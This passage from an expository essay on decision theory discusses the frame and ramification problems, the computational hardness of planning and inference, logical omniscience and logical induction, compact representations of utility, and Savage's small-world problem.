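The law leaves out the direction of causation, since moving a block moves its tag and doesn't unstick it. Several researchers in the 1990s therefore replaced such laws with causal rules. Zhang argues in *Handling Defeasibilities in Action Domains* that solving the ramification problem properly also requires causal rules to allow exceptions. For example, the tag might catch on the corner of B and tear off. Rules with exceptions give an agent sensible predictions in ordinary cases, but she has to check whether any exception applies and may have to withdraw a prediction when she learns more.

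Other changes have nothing to do with the agent. Haddawy and Rendell note that STRIPS can't represent events outside the agent's control, or conditions that must hold during an action, such as wind during sailing. Probability helps in predicting changes the agent doesn't control. Someone who parks a car can't prove that it will still be there tomorrow, but if it has a 0.99 chance of staying there through any given hour, it has a 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79 chance of being there after a day. In the late 1980s, several researchers built systems that reasoned roughly this way about how long facts persist. So planning research and decision theory each needed something from the other.

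Haddawy and Rendell observe that, strictly, an outcome includes every consequence of an action, so an agent would have to project each plan into the future without limit. They suggest giving the agent a goal and considering only plans with at least some fixed probability of achieving it. The agent stops working out a plan once further actions can't change that probability. They acknowledge that this can go badly wrong, since everything the agent might do after the last step it examined could lead to its death. The probability threshold is also arbitrary. If the agent requires a probability of 0.9, it will discard a plan with 0.89, however good that plan is otherwise.

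### How hard the deductions can be

In the blocks example, a person can see almost at once what follows from the axioms, which are written in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can always answer correctly whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. If a conclusion does follow, a systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of it, but if it doesn't, the search may never end. So an agent who uses such a search to check whether her premises imply that an act will start a fire will eventually get her answer if they do, but may wait forever if they don't. While she is waiting, she can't tell which is the case.

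A defender of the theory can answer that practical problems are finite, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of basic facts. Three named blocks have twelve basic facts: six of the form "x is on y", three about which blocks are on the table and three about which are clear. These give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check. Ten blocks have 110 basic facts and about 10³³ combinations. Cleverer methods often succeed without checking every combination, but nobody has found one that stays fast in the worst case. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises in a finite language of yes-or-no facts is coNP-complete. A method that was always fast for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, for which decades of research have found none. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

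STRIPS restricts the language further. If every fact is either true or false and the agent knows the whole starting situation, it can easily predict the result of a given series of actions by applying the lists one step at a time. Finding a series of actions that reaches a goal is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that even deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

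Plans in such a language can also be very long. If twenty facts serve as the digits of a binary counter and each action advances the counter by one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps.

All these results describe worst cases, which an agent may seldom meet. The numbers made the puzzle of the 300 greasy blocks look hopeless, but people solved it quickly. Still, the results mean that there is no general method that a theory of choice could simply assume the agent has. Prediction in STRIPS is easy only because the person who wrote the lists had already worked out what each action changes.

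### Turning stones

Even if every deduction were easy, an agent couldn't make all of them. From "A is on the table" it follows that A is on the table or the moon is made of cheese, that A is on the table or the moon is made of chalk, and so on without end. A logical system permits a very large number of steps at every stage, and Turing, quoted in Icard's *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), thought that the choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The footling reasoner also obeys the rules of logic, but derives irrelevant conclusions.

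Loui calls this the problem of *turning stones*, or how to know which stones not to turn without first turning them. Philosophers and psychologists had often called it the frame problem, which Loui considers a misreading. The distinction matters because an agent can use Reiter's axioms to conclude that moving A leaves B's colour unchanged, but not to decide whether B's colour is worth thinking about. Loui also separates turning stones from what he calls Hamlet's problem, which is how to know that one has thought enough and should act.

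The obvious remedy, checking each fact for relevance and discarding the irrelevant ones, can take too long. If the cook knows 1,000 facts about his kitchen and can check one per second, he will need almost 17 minutes before he can start thinking about the egg. But facts often matter only in combination, as a gas leak and a lit match do, and checking all 499,500 pairs at the same rate would take nearly six days. He could first ask which checks are worth making, but that question has the same form as the original one. Loui points out that the procedure for deciding what is relevant may itself turn out to be irrelevant.

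Icard's answer is that goals should direct inference. A waiter brings three dishes to a table of three and learns who ordered two of them. He concludes that the third dish belongs to the third person and derives nothing else, because his goal is to put each plate in the right place. This works well when the goal determines a specific question. The governor's goal also raised the question of whether people would kill cobras for money, and they would. But he needed to ask whether they would do anything else for the money too, and that was one of a great many further questions his goal allowed.

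Loui's own answer, as in his imagined call to Raiffa, is to start with whatever comes to mind. The analysis will then miss some things that matter and include some that don't. Good search strategies reduce both kinds of mistake, but in his view somebody has to identify the good ones beforehand, outside the deliberation. This is sensible when the situation resembles those the strategies were designed for, but it offers less help with a new kind of decision.

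### A remote digit of π

Expected-utility theory leaves out the work of deriving an act's outcomes because its probability axioms treat every deduction as already made. Savage himself gave the standard example in his 1967 paper *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could change the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but said he couldn't prove it.

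To see why the theory demands this, suppose the digit is 7 and she can have a ticket that pays $10 if it is 7. The digit is the same in every logically possible state, so the ticket yields $10 in all of them, just as $10 in cash would. For Savage, "take the ticket" and "take $10 in cash" are therefore the same act. She has to value them equally and regard a ticket on any other digit as worthless.

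The ordinary axioms of probability give the same result. Suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true in two incompatible ways, either along with A or without it, and the probabilities of incompatible possibilities add:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

In expected-utility theory, if A implies B, an agent who is certain of A must also be certain of B, however long the proof. For example, A might contain the definition of π and the laws of arithmetic, and B might correctly state that a particular digit of π is 7. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. It also applies to the consequences of acts. If the description of an act a and the agent's background knowledge together imply an outcome o, then Pr(o | a) must be 1, even if she has never thought of o.

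Savage handled a cook's uncertainty about whether one bad egg spoils an omelette by distinguishing more states. This method doesn't work for an unknown digit of π. A table with ten columns, one for each digit from 0 to 9, would include nine impossible states, and the agent would have to compute the digit to find out which nine.

The usual argument that incoherent probabilities are irrational relies on bets. A person who gives each digit a probability of 0.1 should be willing to sell the ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7 for $1.50, since she thinks it is worth $1. Because the digit is 7, she then loses $8.50 in every logically possible state. But the buyer can't know that this bet is a sure win unless he has computed the digit, and given what she knows, $1.50 was a good price.

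Logicians who study knowledge have the same difficulty. Haddawy and Rendell discuss a theory in which an agent knows whatever is true in every world compatible with her knowledge. They point out that an agent who knew the basic axioms of arithmetic would then know whether Fermat's last theorem was true, which nobody knew when they wrote this in 1990.

One reply is that requiring logical omniscience is harmless where people first used probability. Someone betting on a few coin tosses can see how all the relevant statements are connected, so it is fair to criticise her for thinking two heads in a row more likely than a head on the first toss. Another reply is that some failures of omniscience are only apparent. In 2026, Schwarz gave the example of someone who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but isn't sure how the Fahrenheit scale works. This person says he doesn't know whether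 it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. That is the same fact about the weather, but he doesn't know that the sentence expresses it. Likewise, someone who is unsure what "dodecahedron" means may say she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces.

This explanation works well for the thermometer but is harder to apply to π, and Schwarz claims only that it covers some cases. A person can know what "π", "digit" and "7" mean, and how a sentence gets its meaning from its words, and still not know whether the sentence about the digit is true. Even if her uncertainty is about the sentence, what she knows about its words, together with arithmetic, already implies the answer, so she has still failed to draw a conclusion from what she knows.

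### Hacking's repair

Hacking took up Savage's question in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He distinguished three ways in which a person can be ignorant of a mathematical fact. She may have an algorithm that would give the answer, but at a cost, as with the digit of π. She may have no algorithm because nobody knows one. Or no algorithm may be possible, as Church and Turing showed for the general question of what follows from what. (This last case applies only to whole classes of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" is correct, but nobody may know which.) Savage's complaint about waste fits only the first case. Without an algorithm, there is no definite price at which a person can comply with the theory, and where no algorithm is possible, there is no general way to comply.

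Hacking also compared a man multiplying binary numbers with a newcomer to the London Underground. The man knows the rules for multiplying 1101 by 1011, but until he has worked through them, he doesn't know that the product is 10001111. The newcomer doesn't know which train to take. It seems natural to treat the newcomer as uncertain and to say that looking at a map would inform him. Multiplying informs the other man in much the same way, since it takes time, can go wrong, and leaves him knowing something new. A follower of Savage will point out, correctly, that the multiplier's knowledge already settles his answer while the newcomer's doesn't. Even so, neither man can act on an answer until he has found it.

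Hacking's repair keeps the form of the probability axioms but narrows the conditions under which they apply. The standard axioms require a person to give every logical truth probability 1, and to add the probabilities of any two incompatible statements to get the probability that one or the other is true. Hacking requires this only when she has found out that the statement is a logical truth or that the two statements are incompatible. He adjusts the betting argument to match. A bet on a mathematical statement pays out only when somebody settles the result, so she counts as irrational if she accepts a set of bets that she would lose under every outcome that is possible as far as she has been able to find out.

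One way to picture this is to list every combination of truth and falsehood that she hasn't yet ruled out. Her probabilities are acceptable if they are a weighted average of those combinations. Take three statements:

- A: the bank is open.
- B: the post office is open.
- C: it is false that the bank and the post office are both closed.

C is logically equivalent to "A or B". Someone who hasn't noticed any connection treats all eight combinations of true and false as possible, and may give A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Once she sees the equivalence, she can rule out four of the combinations. The probability of C must then lie between 0.5 and 0.8, because C is at least as probable as A and no more probable than the sum of A and B. If she also learns that A and B are never true together, C must be exactly 0.8. Each standard rule of probability applies again once she learns the facts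 it depends on.

The repair makes Savage's person rational. She may give each possible digit a probability of 0.1, and computing the correct one becomes a way of gaining information. She must then decide whether the information is worth the computation, which is a decision that a theory of costly computation has to handle. But the repair requires giving up several things.

A theory that only counts the logical connections a person has noticed loses most of its basis for criticising people who don't think. Someone who has noticed no connections among her beliefs may hold almost any probabilities she likes, and she can keep that freedom by never looking for any. The axioms still impose some constraints, though. A logic teacher who has checked a formula many times must be certain of it, even if her beginning students need not be.

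Hacking's theory also gives up the principle that equivalent descriptions have equal value. The ticket on 7 and the $10 in cash are different options until the agent does the computation. Savage proved his theorem for acts whose description makes no difference, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over to Hacking's theory.

Learning also becomes more complicated. The standard rule is that when a person learns E, her new probability for A should be her old probability for A given E. She can follow this rule when she already had a probability for E. But the person with the bank and the post office had never considered the statement "C is equivalent to A or B", so she had no old probability for A given that statement. She needs some other rule for when she notices the connection.

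Hacking's axioms apply to whatever implications an agent has found, but they include no rule for deciding which ones to look for.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Later writers have tried to demand more than Hacking did while still letting an agent be ignorant of mathematics. Haim Gaifman's 2004 theory fixes a limited set of sentences and requires the agent's probabilities to respect any implication she could prove using only sentences in that set.

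An agent may be unsure whether a particular 100-digit number is prime. About one in 230 numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, so if her set includes that fact but few facts about the number itself, she might reasonably assign a probability of 1/230. If she enlarges the set to take account of the last digit, and it is a 7, then neither 2 nor 5 divides the number, and the probability rises to about 1/92, even though she has observed nothing new about the world. If she enlarges the set until it contains a complete test for primes, the probability has to become 0 or 1.

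Gaifman's theory guarantees that no proof using only statements in an agent's chosen set can show her probabilities to be incoherent. If the set is finite, the search for such proofs eventually ends, but it takes longer as the set grows. Her probability for a statement depends on which set she uses. Choosing a set means deciding which considerations to leave out, and although the theory makes that decision explicit, it doesn't specify how to make it.

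*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues presented in 2016, requires much more. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) introduces the subject by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, but it is hard to say why this is a good answer when only one digit can be right.

Garrabrant and his colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the agent's probability for it. Each day a theorem-prover adds to a list of proved results, and traders buy and sell. Every trader is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where the possible gains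 and losses are those under any assignment of truth values consistent with the results proved so far. The agent's probabilities are a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit them. This condition doesn't require the agent to avoid every sure loss, only to avoid exploitation by traders with limited computing power.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that if an agent meets this condition, her probability for each statement converges, and the limits obey the ordinary axioms of probability. They also proved that if a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, her probabilities along the sequence approach 1, even if the proofs take far longer to arrive. If she considers a sequence of statements about ever more remote digits of π, and no trader can find a pattern in them, her probabilities approach 1/10. The theory therefore explains why 1/10 is a good answer even though the digit is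 not random.

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the condition, but it is far too slow to use, because it has to simulate an ever larger collection of traders and search for prices from which none of them can profit. There is also no general rule for how long an agent must wait before her probability for a statement is close to its final value. If there were, a computer could use it to decide which statements have proofs, and Church and Turing showed that this is impossible.

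All these guarantees concern the long run, which is the more serious weakness for someone who has to choose today. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An agent could therefore give arbitrary probabilities for the first million days and still satisfy the definition. The governor had to decide about one bounty on one day, and the theory does not limit what he could have believed about snakes that day.

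## Assigning a utility to every outcome

After an agent has found her acts and worked out what each might bring about, she still needs a utility for every outcome before she can compare the acts. The omelette example needed six utilities, but other decisions can need far more, because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of properties she cares about.

### Counting the descriptions

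Suppose she describes outcomes by n yes-or-no properties, such as whether the money lasts and whether the boat leaks, and any combination of answers is possible. There are 2^n complete descriptions, which answer every question. A partial description can affirm, deny or omit each property, which gives 3^n. If a description may also contain "or", as in "the money lasts or the boat doesn't leak", there is one for every set of complete descriptions, which gives 2^(2^n). Loui uses these counts to show why a theory of choice needs a concise way of stating utilities.

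| Properties | Complete (2^n) | Partial (3^n) | With "or" (2^(2^n)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | a number with 309 digits |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 206 trillion | a number with about 323 million digits |

She doesn't have to judge all of these separately. If she has probabilities and utilities for the complete descriptions, and her values behave like averages, she can value any other description at the probability-weighted average of the complete ones it covers. That leaves 2^n utilities to judge, one for each complete description. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, point out that she can set two of them arbitrarily, since the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. With 10 properties she has 1,022 judgements to make, and with 30 she would need 34 years, making one judgement per second without a break.

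### Few properties, or only goals

Loui observes that decision theorists avoid this burden by assuming that only a few properties are relevant. He notes that Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), a standard philosophical treatment, never explicitly considers a system of more than 2^10 propositions, and that in the largest case the agent is indifferent among all of them. Ten complete descriptions generate 2^10 propositions, and four yes-or-no properties already give sixteen complete descriptions. The assumption is reasonable once someone has picked out the relevant properties, but picking them out is again a search problem.

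Researchers in AI planning avoid this problem in a different way. Their programs can handle a world with hundreds of properties because they distinguish only between outcomes that meet all the goals and outcomes that don't. Describing what the agent wants then takes only a list of goals. But this loses most of the distinctions a utility is meant to capture. If the cook's goal is a six-egg omelette, breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer each have a 0.9 chance of success, so he has no reason to prefer the saucer, although using the bowl may ruin five good eggs. If his goal is an omelette of any size, breaking the egg into the saucer is certain to succeed, but so is throwing the egg away.

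### Adding up the parts

It is also possible to let every property count and assume that utilities are *additive*, meaning that each property adds the same amount whatever the other properties are. Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares whether it is near her work, has a parking space and is quiet. There are eight possible combinations of these properties. If she gives a flat with none of them a utility of 0, she has to assign seven more numbers to complete the table. But if being near work always adds 30, parking 20 and quiet 15, she needs only those three numbers and can get the other four by addition.

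Now suppose that if she lived near work, she would walk there and seldom drive, so a parking space would add only 5. The two advantages together are then worth 35 instead of 50, and she needs a fourth number, −15, for flats that have both.

| The flat's advantages | Additive utility | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| quiet | 15 | 15 |
| parking | 20 | 20 |
| parking, quiet | 35 | 35 |
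| near work | 30 | 30 |
| near work, quiet | 45 | 45 |
| near work, parking | 50 | 35 |
| all three | 65 | 50 |

If she is choosing between a noisy flat with parking and a quiet one without, both near work, the additive figures give the noisy flat a utility of 50 and the quiet one 45. Including the interaction lowers the noisy flat's utility to 35, which makes the quiet flat the better choice.

Three properties can interact in three pairs and once as a group of three, so allowing every interaction brings the total back to seven numbers. Leaving out interactions reduces the total much more when there are more properties. Thirty properties need 30 numbers if their values add, and 435 more if every pair may interact, while the full table needs 1,073,741,823.

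According to Bacchus and Grove, an agent's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each property, if and only if the properties are *additively independent*. This means that she is indifferent between any two gambles that give each property the same probability, even if they combine the properties differently. Two gambles can test this for the flat-hunter. The first gives her an even chance of a flat with both parking and a short walk to work or a flat with neither. The second gives her an even chance of a flat with only the parking or one with only the short walk. None of these flats is quiet. Each gamble gives her a one-half chance of parking and a one-half chance of a short walk. On the additive figures, both gambles are worth 25. With the interaction, the first is worth 17.5 and the second 25, so she isn't indifferent and her utility isn't additive.

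This condition is easy to confuse with a weaker one. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, an agent gives a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. She prefers health whether or not she is rich, and wealth whether or not she is healthy, but her utility is not the sum of a value for each. Equal chances of all four combinations are worth 2 to her, while an even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, because she places extra value on having health and wealth together.

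Her preferences do satisfy *utility independence*, meaning that her ranking of gambles on health doesn't depend on her wealth, and her ranking of gambles on wealth doesn't depend on her health. Her utility formula can therefore include a product. Let h be 2 if she is healthy, w be 1 if she is wealthy, and each be 0 otherwise. Then u = h + w + hw, which is the form Grant and Quiggin required for a safe small world, with k = 1. If thirty properties are related in this way, and every group of them is utility independent of the rest, she needs thirty contributions and one value of k. This formula doesn't fit the flat, because the same k would have to apply to every pair of properties, and living near work interacts with parking but not with quiet.

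### Allowing some interactions

A more flexible method puts properties that interact into groups, which may overlap, and adds the values of the groups. Suppose quiet adds only 10 near work instead of 15, because the woman would work at home less if she lived there. Her utility is then a function of location and parking plus a function of location and quiet. For a given location, the contributions of parking and quiet add, which Bacchus and Grove call *conditional additive independence*. If thirty properties form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, the agent needs 30 single values and 29 interactions, or 59 numbers.

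They prove that a diagram can represent all such independencies. The modeller draws a point for each property and joins two points if the properties remain dependent even when all the others are fixed. The utility function is then a sum with one term for each group of points that are all joined to one another, provided no other point is joined to all of them. This also shortens the expected-utility calculation, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent needs probabilities only for combinations of properties within each group, not for all billion complete descriptions.

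The most general version, in which the groups may overlap in any way, can represent a preference that reverses when another part of the outcome changes. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the example of a diner whose preference between red and white wine depends on the main course. The two medicines, each good alone but harmful together, are another example. The paper then assumes that no such reversals occur, on the ground that most decision problems have none.

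These methods reduce the work of assigning utilities only if the agent already knows which properties interact. Thirty properties have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so checking them all would cancel much of that reduction. Bacchus and Grove think people are fairly good at judging what is relevant to what, though they doubt anyone could find the most general kind of independence by looking for it directly. Loui would let the agent add by default and record the exceptions she knows about. That is practical, but if she misses an exception, she will get a wrong number. If the woman never thinks about how she would get to work, she will value the noisy flat at 50, and no later step in the calculation will correct it.

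### Could an agent store her preferences?

A follower of Savage might say that nobody needs a list of utilities, because they can be derived from preferences. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock grants that the derivation is valid but argues that an agent could not keep a preference ranking in memory and calculate utilities from it, because the ranking would be too long.

An agent who cares about 30 properties has about 2 × 10^14 partial descriptions to rank. Pollock cites an estimate that human memory holds around 10^9 bits, which is roughly one bit for each of the complete descriptions alone, and one bit is far too little to record a place in a ranking. He thinks people care about at least 150 such properties, and puts the number of items to rank at 2^300, more than the number of particles in the universe. This figure is too high because it includes contradictory combinations, such as a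 flat that is both quiet and not quiet. Without those, there are 3^150 descriptions, or about 4 × 10^71, which is fewer than the number of particles but still far too many to memorise.

The natural reply is that people generate preferences from rules when they need them, rather than storing a ranking. Pollock considers several ways of doing this. The agent could omit properties that make no difference, and rank "near work with a green door" wherever she ranks "near work". This removes the irrelevant properties but leaves all the combinations of things she cares about. She might then try to work out the rank of a combination from the ranks of its parts, but ranks don't contain enough information. The flat-hunter ranks location above parking and parking above quiet. If their values are 30, 20 and 15, then parking and quiet together are worth 35, which is more than location. If location is worth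 40 instead, the order of the three is unchanged, but location is worth more than parking and quiet together.

She therefore needs numerical values as well as a ranking. Pollock's agent stores numbers, adds them by default, and makes a separate entry for a combination only when the sum would be wrong. For 150 properties, this takes about 300 entries, plus the exceptions. When two stored combinations overlap, the agent subtracts the value of the part they share to avoid counting it twice. If location and parking together are worth 35, location and quiet 40, and location alone 30, a flat with all three is worth 35 + 40 − 30 = 45.

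This is a strong argument against a stored list but a weaker one against rules. "Compare location first, then parking, then quiet" ranks all eight flats without any numbers, and a similar rule for thirty properties ranks a billion descriptions. Such rules work less well when there is risk. If the woman always takes the better chance of living near work, and considers the rest only to break ties, she will give up guaranteed parking and quiet for an extra one-in-a-million chance of a short walk. Savage's postulates exclude such a ranking, and no set of utilities fits it.

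A better rule would start from preferences among gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between a flat with parking and a two-thirds chance of one near work, where losing means a flat with none of the advantages. Then parking is worth two-thirds as much as location. If she is also indifferent between a quiet flat and an even chance of one near work, quiet is worth half as much as location. These two indifferences, with a rule for adding and a list of exceptions, determine everything that Pollock's numbers determine, and take up no more room. So his argument shows that an agent must compute most of her preferences from a small store, but not that the store contains values instead of preferences. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, also holds that computational efficiency can't settle which of the two is more basic. He thinks some patterns in people's choices are easier to explain if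 preferences are more basic.

### Where the stored values come from

On either view, the agent needs a source for the contents of the store. Pollock rejects desires, an obvious source, because a desire can rest on a mistaken forecast. He describes a woman who longs to travel abroad and then finds the flights tedious, the food unpleasant and the company of strangers frightening. She had overlooked the flights and wrongly expected to like the food. Her desire disappears once she knows what travel is like, and Pollock thinks she would be irrational if it didn't.

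He bases values instead on how much a person likes her situation as a whole while she is in it. The value of a feature is the change in this liking that she can expect it to cause, added up over the time the change lasts. When you consider making a sandwich, you count the slight effort of going to the kitchen and preparing it, the pleasure of eating it and the relief from hunger, and you assume that nothing else affects how much you like your situation. On this account, a utility is an estimate of causes and effects that a person learns from experience. The account also gives her a reason to add the values of features by default, because people ordinarily assume that a cause will keep working when another is present. They drop this assumption when they know that the two interfere, as when eating a dill pickle affects how much you enjoy the vanilla ice cream that follows.

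Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting*, calls the same theory somewhat reminiscent of Jeremy Bentham, who measured value by pleasure. It faces some of the same objections as Bentham's. It requires liking to come in amounts that can be added together, which Pollock admits is a big assumption. Also, a parent who buys life insurance seems to value her children's security after her death, when she can no longer like or dislike anything. The thought of that security may please her now, but she would hardly accept the thought without the policy.

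The store is also least useful for new kinds of outcome. Pollock's default calculation gives a property with no entry a value of 0, whether the property makes no difference or the agent knows nothing about it.

### Retiring at 60

A decision analyst usually finds out a client's utilities by asking questions, which assumes that the client has answers to report. Doyle and Thomason question this assumption with a story about Aethelred, who visits a financial planner. He is restless at work, more timid about financial risk than he used to be, and uneasy about his health. Out of all this he forms the goal of retiring at 60.

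The planner describes some ways of doing it, and Aethelred dislikes them all. When the planner asks why he wants to retire at 60, he can't find a compelling reason. He picked the number arbitrarily, and his reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger. The planner adds that a large proportion of early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. Aethelred decides to stay in his job for at least five more years and try to like his work better.

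The view that he retrieved his utilities can explain much of this. Suppose a contented retirement is worth 100 to him, a restless one 20 and his present job 60. If he thinks he has a 0.8 chance of being contented, retiring scores 84. If the planner's remark lowers his estimate to 0.4 without changing his utilities, retiring scores 52, and he should keep his job.

This doesn't explain why he named an age for which he had no reason, or why his salary came to matter more to him as he talked. Perhaps he had always cared about his salary and had merely failed to attend to it. If so, his answers shouldn't depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a planner who began with his health would have left him determined to retire, and one who began with his pension would have kept him at work. Then no single set of stored utilities would explain both results, unless the two planners also gave him different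 information. Doyle and Thomason describe only one interview, so we can't tell whether a different order would have changed his answers. They think the planner changed his preferences, or the importance he gave them, during the conversation, without brainwashing or compelling him.

Pollock's theory suggests that Aethelred retrieved the values of the parts and constructed the total. He may well have arrived with a settled dislike of boredom and liking for security, and used them to work out what retirement would be worth. His wish to retire at 60 was then a forecast, like the other woman's wish to travel. But he still had to settle which possibilities to evaluate. *Locating values in the space of possibilities* argues that the possibilities a person represents are part of the basis of her valuing and don't merely reflect values she already has. An ideal agent could in principle derive which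 possibilities are worth representing from her values and expectations, but people don't do this. If this is right, and Aethelred had never thought of staying at work and trying harder to enjoy it, he had no utility for that option to retrieve when he walked in.

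## Whether an outcome keeps its value when it is described more finely

Aethelred put a high value on retiring at 60 until his planner told him what retirement might be like. "Retiring at 60" covers many different futures, and he had valued it before distinguishing any of them. Any utility in a decision table could change in the same way, because one can always describe its outcome in more detail. A decision-maker can safely leave detail out only if adding it wouldn't change her choice.

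### The coherence assumption

Suppose an outcome o can come about in several more detailed ways, its refinements, and exactly one of them will occur if o does. The *coherence assumption* is that

U(o) = Σ Pr(r | o) × U(r), summed over the refinements r of o.

A sailor is choosing between a year at home, worth 100 to her, and a year on a boat that is equally likely to be seaworthy, worth 200, or unseaworthy, worth 20. She now asks whether her money will last. Suppose that on a seaworthy boat it has a 0.75 chance of lasting, and that she values the year at 260 if it does and 20 if it doesn't. The average is 0.75 × 260 + 0.25 × 20 = 200, which matches her earlier figure, so she should still sail. But suppose she values a year on a seaworthy boat with enough money at only 220. The average falls to 170, sailing is worth 0.5 × 170 + 0.5 × 20 = 95, and she should stay at home. Her values of 200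 and 220 violate the coherence assumption, and her choice depends on which one she uses.

When the assumption holds, a short table and a long one usually give the same answer. Putting the equation into the formula for expected utility gives

EU(a) = Σ Σ Pr(o | a) × Pr(r | o) × U(r), summed over outcomes and their refinements.

The product of the two probabilities is the chance that act a leads to r by way of o, so this is the expected utility computed from the detailed outcomes. It also requires that, once o has occurred, the act that led to it does not affect how likely each refinement is. Suppose a woman can get home by midnight on foot or by taxi, and is more likely to arrive soaked if she walks. Then no single value for "home by midnight" will be right for both acts.

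Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* avoids this problem by not having a separate class of outcomes. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes his framework, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped develop, as covering any proposition the agent can meaningfully entertain, including propositions about what she will do. Jeffrey values each proposition at the probability-weighted average of the ways it could be true, so "home by midnight on foot" and "home by midnight by taxi" have their own values. This makes the coherence assumption a basic rule of the theory, and the agent never needs to start from a most detailed level of description, a requirement that gave Savage some trouble in his own theory.

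### Jones buys a car

Savage confined his theory to small worlds. He couldn't say how to choose them, but he tried to describe a satisfactory one. In his example, a man named Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money and go without a car.

Savage lists some of the uncertainties left out by the simplest analysis, which treats these as three certain enjoyments. The convertible is more fragile, and only a long vacation in a warm and scenic part of the country would make up for that. If somebody in the family fell ill, Jones would wish he had kept the money. If prices were about to rise sharply, he would be glad to have spent it on almost anything durable. So each supposedly certain enjoyment is a gamble, and Savage concludes that a consequence is an idealisation that perhaps nobody can approximate well.

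He therefore defines a small world in terms of a *grand world*, in which states and consequences are complete in every detail. A state of the small world is a set of grand-world states, such as all those in which Jones draws ticket number 7. A consequence in the small world is an *act* in the grand world. For example, "owning the convertible" is a function whose value is a sunny vacation in some grand-world states and a hospital bill Jones can't pay in others. This is still a simplification because, as Savage notes, a prize of money is really an opportunity to choose among many purchases. He represents each opportunity by the best act it makes available.

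Savage builds in the coherence assumption by definition, stipulating that a person prefers one small-world act to another exactly when she prefers the corresponding grand-world act. The utility of "owning the convertible" is therefore its expected utility over everything that might follow. This settles what the utility ought to be, but it gives no reason to expect that Jones, who hasn't thought about the vacation, will give that number when asked.

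Describing outcomes in more detail also makes another of Savage's assumptions harder to satisfy. To derive utilities, he supposes that every consequence has a constant act, one that produces it in every state. Such an act is just about imaginable for "a six-egg omelette" but impossible for "a convertible, enjoyed on a long vacation in good health", because in some states Jones is in hospital. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, prove that a much weaker assumption is enough if utilities are needed only for gambles with finitely many results: there are at least two constant acts that the agent does not value equally. Their result removes an obstacle to making outcomes more detailed, but Jones still has to value the detailed outcomes consistently with the rough ones.

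### How a small world gives the wrong probabilities

Savage found, to his surprise, that the utilities of a small world carry over from the grand world automatically, while the probabilities may not. Suppose a convertible is worth 30 to Jones if the summer is hot and 10 if it is cool, he thinks the two equally likely, and winning nothing is worth 0. The convertible's small-world utility is the average, 20. A dealer offers him a ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is hot. The ticket is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15.

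Savage infers people's probabilities from their preferences. Jones will be indifferent between this ticket and a three-in-four chance of the convertible in an ordinary lottery, since 0.75 × 20 is also 15. Anyone who looks only at the small world will conclude that Jones gives a hot summer a probability of 0.75. A ticket that wins if the summer is cool is worth 5, which suggests a probability of 0.25. The two probabilities add up to 1, and nothing in Jones's behaviour looks irrational, but he actually thinks hot and cool summers are equally likely.

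In general, let g and h be two small-world consequences, with h the better. If P is the person's real probability for an event B, and E stands for an average over the grand world, the probability that shows up in the small world is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

For Jones this is 0.5 × 30/20 = 0.75. Savage calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies all his postulates, and a *microcosm* only if its probabilities are also right. In a pseudo-microcosm, the distorted probabilities and averaged utilities together still rank every act correctly. Mistakes come from combining real probabilities with averaged utilities. If Jones multiplies his real probability of 0.5 by the averaged utility of 20, he will value the ticket at 10 and swap it for something worth 12.

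The small world is a microcosm when the difference in value between the prizes is the same, on average, whatever event occurs. Numbered tickets drawn from a drum meet this condition, because the number on a ticket has no bearing on how much Jones would enjoy a car. Savage thinks we are very unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm. But he admits he has no practical test for telling them apart, since applying his condition seems to require knowledge of the grand world. He calls this "ground for caution".

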